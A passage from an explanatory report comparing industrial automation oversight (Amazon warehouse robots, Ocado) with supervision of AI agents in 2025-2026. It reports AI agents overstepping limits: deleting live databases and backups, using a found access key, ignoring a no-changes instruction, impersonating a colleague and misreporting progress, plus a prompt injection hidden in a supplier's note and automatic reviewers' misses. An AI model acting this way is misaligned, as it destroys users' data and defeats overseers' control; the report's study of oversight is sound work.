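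Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check this analysis. In 2022, Core AI disputed that speed caused injuries and reported that faster workers had fewer of them. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether slowness led to injury or injury led to slowness. A Pennsylvania worker told the committee about slowing from 212 picks an hour to 55 after a shoulder injury. Core AI also had no data on the speed managers expected of each person, and it acknowledged that high targets might make people rush and hurt themselves.

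Core AI recommended against a trial of pod gapping, and Amazon did not run one. Two of the company's teams disagreed about whether slower robots would prevent injuries, and a trial was the obvious way to find out. Amazon could have added the gap at randomly chosen stations for a few months and compared them with the rest.

### The limit of 1,940 picks

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the risk to the lower back became too high. It set the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding two half-hour breaks. The table compares this limit with other rates in the committee's report, assuming nine hours of work.

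| Picking at robotic sites | Items per hour | Items per shift | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's limit | 216 | 1,940 | 17 |
| Average that Elderwand found | 266 | 2,398 | 14 |
| Rate in Soteria's 2020 analysis | 282 | 2,538 | 13 |
| Busiest sites, according to Elderwand | over 333 | over 3,000 | under 11 |
| Target that some workers reported | 350 | 3,150 | 10 |

The Elderwand team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of injuries to muscles and joints by 19.1%. The team seems to have assumed that risk falls in exact proportion to picks, since going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction. Elsewhere, it reported that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by only 0.7 to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by 3 or 4%. The benefit may therefore have been much smaller than the committee's account suggests, though in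 a workforce this large even a 3% reduction could prevent many injuries.

The team proposed using software to enforce the limit. Amazon already had a program that offered workers a 30-second break every hour to stretch or breathe deeply, but an internal document said the program had not reduced these injuries. Under the new plan, the software would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast and display a message telling them to rest.

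The team planned to check for disruption to operations before a full trial, using a test too small to show any effect on injuries. Amazon later told the committee that the breaks "were not effective", but its witness in a court case gave the technical reason that the software could not enforce the limit. That problem is a reason to fix the software or set lower targets, but it does not show that fewer repetitions would fail to protect workers' backs. According to the committee, Amazon never enforced the limit.

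### Amazon's reply

Amazon called the report "wrong on the facts" and said it was based on selective, outdated information. It called Soteria "analytically unsound" and said the company had never used it. Amazon's strongest evidence was a case in Washington state, where the safety regulator had accused the company of exposing workers to dangerous physical strain. After six weeks of testimony, a judge dismissed the citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. An appeal ruling upheld the decision.

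This weakens the case that Amazon's pace was dangerous enough to be unlawful. But it doesn't explain why leaders turned down Soteria's proposals in 2020. Core AI did not examine the study until 2022, and the reason in the 2020 document was productivity, not poor methods.

Amazon also argued that speed could not be causing injuries, because injuries had fallen while deliveries became faster. But the company says faster delivery comes from keeping products closer to customers and removing steps, not from pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are weak evidence of how fast pickers work, and even weaker evidence of whether faster picking hurts them.

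Amazon reports that its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023, and that its rate of injuries that caused someone to miss work fell by 75%. By October 2026, it was reporting worldwide reductions in these rates of 43% and 70% since 2019, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

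The gap between the two US figures matters because recordable injuries include those that cause missed work. Suppose half of the recordable injuries in 2019 caused someone to miss work. For every 100 injuries in 2019, there would be 72 in 2023, and 12.5 of those would cause missed work. The less serious injuries would have risen from 50 to 59.5. They would have risen as long as more than about 37% of the 2019 injuries caused missed work, and Amazon's figures would then fit the pattern that Burtch and colleagues found. The figures could also mean that Amazon got better at finding light duties for injured people so that they didn't have to stay home.

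The committee accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data, which the company denied. Part of the dispute is about which employers Amazon can fairly be compared with. The committee found that Amazon's warehouses had over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average, while Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouse companies that have more than 1,000 employees.

The investigators had only part of the evidence. Staff told O'Donovan and Gurley, in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, that they chose not to subpoena Amazon because of "political headwinds". The 135 workers the investigators interviewed had come forward themselves and may have had worse experiences than most. The internal documents are stronger evidence because Amazon employees wrote them for their own managers, but the committee saw only some of Soteria's reports and one from Elderwand.

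### Who could slow the robots down

A technician in a vest could stop nearby robots without asking anyone, while a picker whose back hurt had no similar way to delay the next pod. The picker could work more slowly, but Amazon sent automatic warnings to the slowest 5%. In October 2020 it lowered the threshold to 3%, as Soteria had suggested, and later restored it to 5%. At least in 2020, the warnings went only to people working at less than half the expected rate, so a brief rest alone would not have triggered one.

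Amazon's safety researchers could measure the problem and propose a slower pace, but they could not impose one. In a mine, a controller who hears that a road is wet can lower the trucks' speed at once. The warehouse already had a comparable control, pod gapping, and Soteria recommended using it more. Only senior leaders could decide to use it for safety, and they were also responsible for delivering orders on time.

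There are good reasons not to give individual pickers this authority. A gap at one station could delay orders that also need items from other stations, and a company needs a way to weigh injuries against late deliveries. It would have been more practical to let a site safety manager add a gap for a limited time. Amazon could then have checked whether injuries fell and how many orders were late.

The documents show that a company can give people full authority to stop a machine in an emergency and almost none to run it more slowly every day. Emergency stops are brief and rare, so they reduce output very little. A ten-second gap before every pod would reduce output on every shift, and the benefit would appear only months later, in injury figures. Nothing in the documents indicates that safety staff once had the authority to slow the machines and lost it, so they are not evidence of erosion.

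Outside rules can shift this balance. O'Donovan and Gurley reported that in June 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for violating a state law on quotas that endanger workers' health.

### Helpers outside the robot area

Robot arms may eventually replace pickers, and they create more of the kind of work that remote crane operators do. Only some of an arm's failures need human help, because it can often retry a failed grasp on its own. In the trial that *Stow* describes, the robot sometimes failed to insert an item but kept hold of it, and could put it back in the queue for another attempt.

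Vulcan, the Amazon arm that takes items out of pods, needed people more often. In a trial in early 2025, Amazon assigned it 6,561 picks and it completed 4,690, or 71.5%, according to BTW Media. Huxiu reports that it attempted only 5,157. In most of the cases it did not attempt, the software could not find a way to reach the item. If people took over every pick Vulcan did not complete, they handled 1,871, more than one in four.

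The arm succeeded in 91% of its attempts, but that figure alone makes it look far more independent than it was. The handovers took up the picker's time and also added traffic to the robot floor, because the pod had to make another trip to a person's station.

Other companies use helpers outside the warehouse. The arm's software sends a picture of the difficult item to someone at a screen, who marks where to grip it. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that sells such a service, has advertised that one person can support up to 50 robots. This is a supplier's maximum, like ABB's figure of 25 cranes per operator.

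Suppose each of 50 arms picks 600 items an hour and needs help with 1% of them. One helper working without a break would receive 300 requests an hour and have 12 seconds for each, which may be enough to mark a box on a picture. If a new product confused the arms and the failure rate doubled, half the requests would go unanswered, and those arms would stand still. Helpers could become as overloaded as mine controllers, though a delay here usually means a late parcel rather than a collision.

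Amazon has also used remote reviewers to check its warehouse camera footage. In 2022, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, reported that reviewers in India and Costa Rica were watching the clips. The cameras tracked where workers placed items in the pods, and the reviewers helped to check and improve the software that interpreted the footage. They corrected records after the event and had no control over the robots or the pace of work.

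This kind of review can make a system more reliable. For *Stow*, human observers classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The robot's software could label dropped items and unproductive attempts automatically, but people confirmed those labels. They also recorded problems that were harder to define and that the software could not recognise, such as an item hanging out of its compartment.

### A fire on the grid

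Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that drive on top of a large metal grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. In July 2021, three of the robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado closed the site and cancelled thousands of orders.

No one was in the path of the collision, because people do not work on the grid while robots are running. But keeping people away can make a fire harder to deal with, since nobody is nearby to notice the first smoke and firefighters have to reach machines packed closely above stored goods. Stopping a robot safely is not enough either, because it can keep burning after it stops and the robots around it can catch fire.

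Ocado already knew the danger of fire from February 2019, when an electrical fault in a robot's charging unit started a fire that destroyed its warehouse in Andover. A remote supervisor of such a warehouse needs smoke and heat alarms as well as a map of the robots, and the authority to call the fire service immediately.

### Amazon's robots and hiring in 2026

By October 2026, Amazon had more than 1 million robots and about 1.5 million workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a loose estimate of as many as 1.5 million robots.

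Most of Amazon's robots move things. Huxiu reports that only a few thousand are arms that can handle products or packages. Amazon planned to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. It announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by February 2026.

Amazon's long-term plans would change the workforce more. The New York Times found that Amazon's robotics group aimed to automate 75% of operations and that the company hoped to avoid hiring more than half a million people by 2033, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025). Amazon would otherwise have added these jobs as it grew, so the plan would not require dismissals on that scale.

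Tye Brady, Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 employees could have "a thousand or more" in future. Brady argued that more robots would lead to more orders, and to more errors and unusual cases that people have to resolve. This is possible, but only if orders at the site grow enough to offset the fall in labour per order. A warehouse that needed half as much labour for each order would have to handle twice as many orders to keep all 1,000 people.

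Amazon still hires extra workers for its busiest season, and it planned to take on more than 300,000 for the 2026 holidays, 20% more than the year before (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). Many will be new to the work during the same weeks of the year in which Burtch and colleagues found the sharpest rise in minor injuries at robotic sites.

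## How people supervise AI agents, 2025 to 2026

People usually supervise AI agents on the same screen they use for the rest of their work. Most of the evidence concerns agents that write and run code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the developer interface to the company's Claude models.

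### One task and the points where a person can act

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository or changed its account name back.

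A person overseeing this task could have intervened at four points. Before the start, they could have given the agent an account without administrator rights. They could have required approval for changes to user accounts and refused to let the agent rename one. During the run, they could have interrupted the agent after it had reported several times that it was waiting. At the end, they could have reviewed the result. They would have seen immediately that there was no server, but would have found the renamed account only by also checking the chat system.

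Commercial coding agents offer the same four points. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a sandbox sets permissions by limiting where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. To go beyond those limits, the agent has to ask, and the user can allow either that single request or all similar ones until the session ends.

Intervening late is less useful because errors tend to start early. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log during the run might have caught many of these errors. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and contrary evidence is easier to spot after a run is known to have failed.

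### How often people step in

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed answers about 86 systems, in 26 fields, that were in regular use or on trial. They report that 68% of the systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

Both percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% represents about 23. Respondents could choose more than one evaluation method, and 52% chose having an AI model judge the output. The answers therefore show that most teams used human checks, but not that they relied mainly on them. Evaluation here also includes testing during development, which is not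 oversight of a running agent.

The study's 20 interviews show that teams closely limited what agents could do on their own because many had no automatic way to tell whether an agent's work was correct. With an agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, the first sign of a mistake may be a delay in a patient's approval. Some teams gave agents read-only access, so an agent could write a bug report but not change the live system. Others had an AI model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to an expert, and had people check a random sample of the rest. The sample can reveal errors in answers the model rated with high confidence.

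Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and coding agents have since worked for longer without help. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was still about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes suggest that the agent needed less help, though staff may also have learned to give it clearer instructions.

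People also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Over a ten-hour working day, that would be more than six agents at a time on average. Nobody could closely read that many logs as they appeared, so these users must have relied on the agents to ask for help or checked the results afterwards. If the agents also worked overnight, nobody may have been watching them then.

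On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that has misunderstood its task has no reason to ask for clarification, and the agent that renamed its account did not ask.

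### How much review an agent needs

How much human review an agent needs depends both on its accuracy and on whether it is less confident when it is wrong, because reviewers can then concentrate on the answers it is unsure about. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

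GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. With Sonnet 5, clinicians would have 96 fewer cases to check per 1,000, which would save 16 hours at ten minutes a case.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

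Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, but had none review the cases. On that assumption, the combined reliability was 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. These figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it kept, and GPT-5.4 in about 78%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

The exact gap in review depends partly on which thresholds were available. Some systems stated only a few levels of confidence, so a small change in the threshold sent many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to a person.

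The assumption about reviewers matters more. The researchers calculated that GPT-5.4 would still have met the target if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. If tired clinicians were right only 75% of the time, GPT-5.4 would miss it with no change to the system itself. A company that uses such a test to decide how much review its agent needs therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as the agent's.

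### What happens when people approve every step

Approval prompts are a poor use of reviewers' attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since a careful person would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

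Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| Dangerous command | Number | Share |
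|---|---|---|
| Only the automatic check blocked it | 800 | 76.0% |
| Both blocked it | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither blocked it | 110 | 10.4% |

Adding a tester to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had none of their own data at risk, so real users might catch more dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic, which ran the study, also benefits when customers let agents work for longer.

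Many users had already begun avoiding permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Frequent prompts can therefore leave a user less protected than a few well-chosen ones.

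Both companies now offer an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's example from internal use covers 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At ten seconds each, 720 approval prompts would take a person two hours, which is enough time to spend 40 minutes on each of the agent's three questions.

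Automatic reviewers can miss actions the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of one such reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls the automatic reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

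### Erosion or a better use of attention

Claude Code users individually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. User interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, over a similar range of experience. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

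The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. Someone who approves each step can redirect the agent at the next approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Without those prompts, interrupting is the only way to redirect it. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who gave up. The figures are consistent with active monitoring, but they do not show that experienced users would notice a harmful action in time.

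Automatic approval does not fit the definition of erosion if it removes checks that caught very little and gives people more time for the remaining decisions. Users also keep their authority, because they can interrupt the agent or return to manual approval. Anthropic made automatic checking the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

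Oversight would erode if people stopped approving agents' actions and did not monitor them either. The risk is greatest for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface. At that rate, a person asked to approve only irreversible actions would see 80 prompts in 10,000 actions, few enough to read properly. But these actions are hard to recognise in advance, since an agent may mistake a shared system for a test copy.

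The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that companies can choose how much autonomy to design into an agent, however capable it is. For example, a company could let a very capable agent edit code freely but require a person to approve every deletion of customer data.

### Deleted databases and a lost television season

Several well-known failures happened too fast for anyone to interrupt. In April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the live database of the start-up PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. The company had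 in effect given the agent permission by leaving the key where it could find it.

In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 460 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. A person who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost several thousand files. Only tighter permissions, a check before the command ran or a separate backup could have prevented the loss.

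In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backups reportedly failed too, so the editors had to edit the season again. The producers postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work.

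In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a project's live database while the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching. It would also have helped in July 2026, when an agent mistook a live database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab.

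The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool. A senior engineer who reads a whole change is more likely to find a fault than a user who clicks through approval prompts, but only if the engineer has time to read it. If AI tools double the number of changes but the number of senior engineers stays the same, each change gets half as much attention.

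Nobody knows how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and a list of known cases cannot give a failure rate without the number of tasks agents completed safely.

### Review falls behind output

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of code from autonomous systems quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. The clearest figures on the shortage of reviewers come from a related task, checking the security flaws that AI finds in existing software.

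Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let security researchers and software makers use its models to find security flaws. It reports some of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed Anthropic's public list as of 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the breakdown.

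| Flaws on Anthropic's list, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Published on the list | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Of these, marked fixed | 217 |
| Of these, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, not yet reported | 193 |

Only 4% of the real, distinct flaws were marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the list and marked 15 more flaws as fixed.

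People were the bottleneck in both checking flaws and repairing them. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its staff had checked only about 6,000. It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This moved the checking to maintainers, who know the software better but also have to write the repairs.

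Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed or began to assess, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. If each took half an hour to check, he would spend 17 hours on the 34. Checking a report is oversight of the AI system's work and repairing a flaw is other residual work, but both take up the same maintainer's time.

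More flaws have probably been repaired than Anthropic's list marks as fixed. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marked fixed, and noted that Anthropic updates the list only occasionally. Outsiders can see only the open-source flaws, and partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair their own software without announcing it. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has criticised the project from the start. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of its criticism misreads Anthropic's figures.

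On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher count, with confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%. Anthropic may have caught up on its records, so maintainers didn't necessarily repair 400 flaws in the four weeks between counts. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait only 30 days before publishing details of serious flaws, which will give maintainers less time to repair them.

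### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

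The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the database deletions, though it would cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

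Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of systems per person. An employer could give a recruiter the power to overrule an agent but only ten seconds to review each applicant. Anthropic's testers also had the power to refuse the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. A company that wants to show its oversight is effective could run a similar test by mixing known errors into the recruiter's normal work and counting how many the recruiter catches.

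## Which industrial lessons apply to AI agents

Researchers have started to compare supervising AI agents with supervising industrial automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's ironies also apply to agents, because people who oversee agents for long periods lose the attention and skill they need to judge the agents' work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) links alarm management, an old problem in control rooms, to the choice of which agents to watch. These comparisons are general, but the records from mines, ports and warehouses show which oversight arrangements failed and how.

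### Exceptions and the map

Like driverless trucks, AI agents need people to resolve exceptions, and several agents may wait for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

Unlike a truck blocked by a rock, which can only wait, an AI agent can ask early, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang used this flexibility in a rule for when to ask, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the rule reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules. The simple queue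 model that describes a mine controller's workload may therefore overstate the delays with well-designed agents.

The model assumes that each agent knows what information it lacks. Trucks stop under fixed rules, for example when a sensor detects an object, but an agent has to recognise that it has a problem. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" never recognised that it had one.

Companies can also change how readily agents ask for help. Wang, Liu and Wang report that customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable follow escalation rules, and that the company can adjust the thresholds when staffing is tight. This may be sensible for minor questions about a booking. But if a company makes its agents ask less often only because it is short of staff, oversight weakens, and the drop in escalations will make the agents look better than they are.

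Mines also need people to keep the trucks' virtual map correct. The closest agent case occurred in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

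The turning loop in the August 2014 collision also existed only in software. But trucks cannot edit their map, and they stop using a road once a builder deletes it. Agents write to the shared records they rely on, and in AI Village the false belief also survived in their own memories. Recording who created each file, and on what evidence, would have made the empty file easier to recognise. Someone would still have to check those records, and the work grows with every agent that can add to them.

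### Handovers and mode errors

Users could easily make a mode error with Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox for commands does not cover the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services, which still run directly on the user's computer. Someone who sees the sandbox is on may believe it confines the whole agent. A light can show a truck's mode because the truck is in only one mode at a time, but different parts of an agent can be under different restrictions at once.

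In the December 2019 near miss, the workers saw two stationary trucks but didn't know what was keeping them still. Someone approving an agent's next step may likewise see an action that looks harmless without knowing what led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient.

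They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
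| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. With each of them, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. A better display therefore helps with handovers to a person, as it did in control rooms, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI agents of the light on a truck.

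### One fault in many agents

A network failure can stop a whole fleet of trucks, and agents that depend on one model provider can also fail together. In a study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 runs of one system and found that the provider's content filter had cut off 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A mine controller notices immediately when every truck stops, but someone reading these answers might not have known that the run had been cut off.

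Agents can also all make the same mistake and keep working. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a hundred agents misread a new type of invoice in the same way, each would finish its task and no alarm would sound. A backup network would not help. Using models from different companies might help, but the agents in AI Village already came from several.

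### Fences around agents

Separation is the industrial lesson that transfers best to AI agents. The closest equivalent is the sandbox, which, like a fence around a container yard, lets people stop checking actions that cannot do much harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict files as well as network access, because an agent with free access to files could escape and reach the network. According to TrueFoundry, a software company, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests.

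But the sandbox is a weaker barrier than the fence. A document entering a sandbox can contain text that redirects the agent, as the supplier's note did, whereas a container entering a port cannot give instructions to a crane. An agent allowed to contact an outside server can also send data there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along such permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because people have to configure each new capability.

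A mine also has a boundary, and its owner sets the rules for everyone inside, but an agent on an open network may deal with other companies' systems. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent data or made a binding commitment to another organisation, its owner can't reverse this alone. That takes the other side's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work far more slowly than the agent. Separation therefore suits an agent that edits a test copy of a program much better than one that negotiates with suppliers.

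### Authority to slow the work

Amazon's safety researchers could recommend a longer gap between pods but could not order one. Most users can interrupt an agent, the equivalent of an emergency stop, but slowing a whole group of agents because their reviewers are overloaded requires a different authority. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person. Above that limit, the system must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

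Pausing software usually costs a company less than pausing a ship or a warehouse. But the person supervising an agent is often the person who wants its work finished, and so has a reason not to pause it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not benefit from approving the output. Requiring such an overseer would be excessive for a small edit, but it is realistic for changes to a live system, where a colleague often reviews the work anyway.

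That colleague may need the authority to limit how much work arrives. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic approval mode submit about 25% more code changes, so reviewers working the same hours would have about 20% less time for each change.

### What happens after a stop

A haul truck is usually safe once it stops, but stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and staff using either one may think customers are missing.

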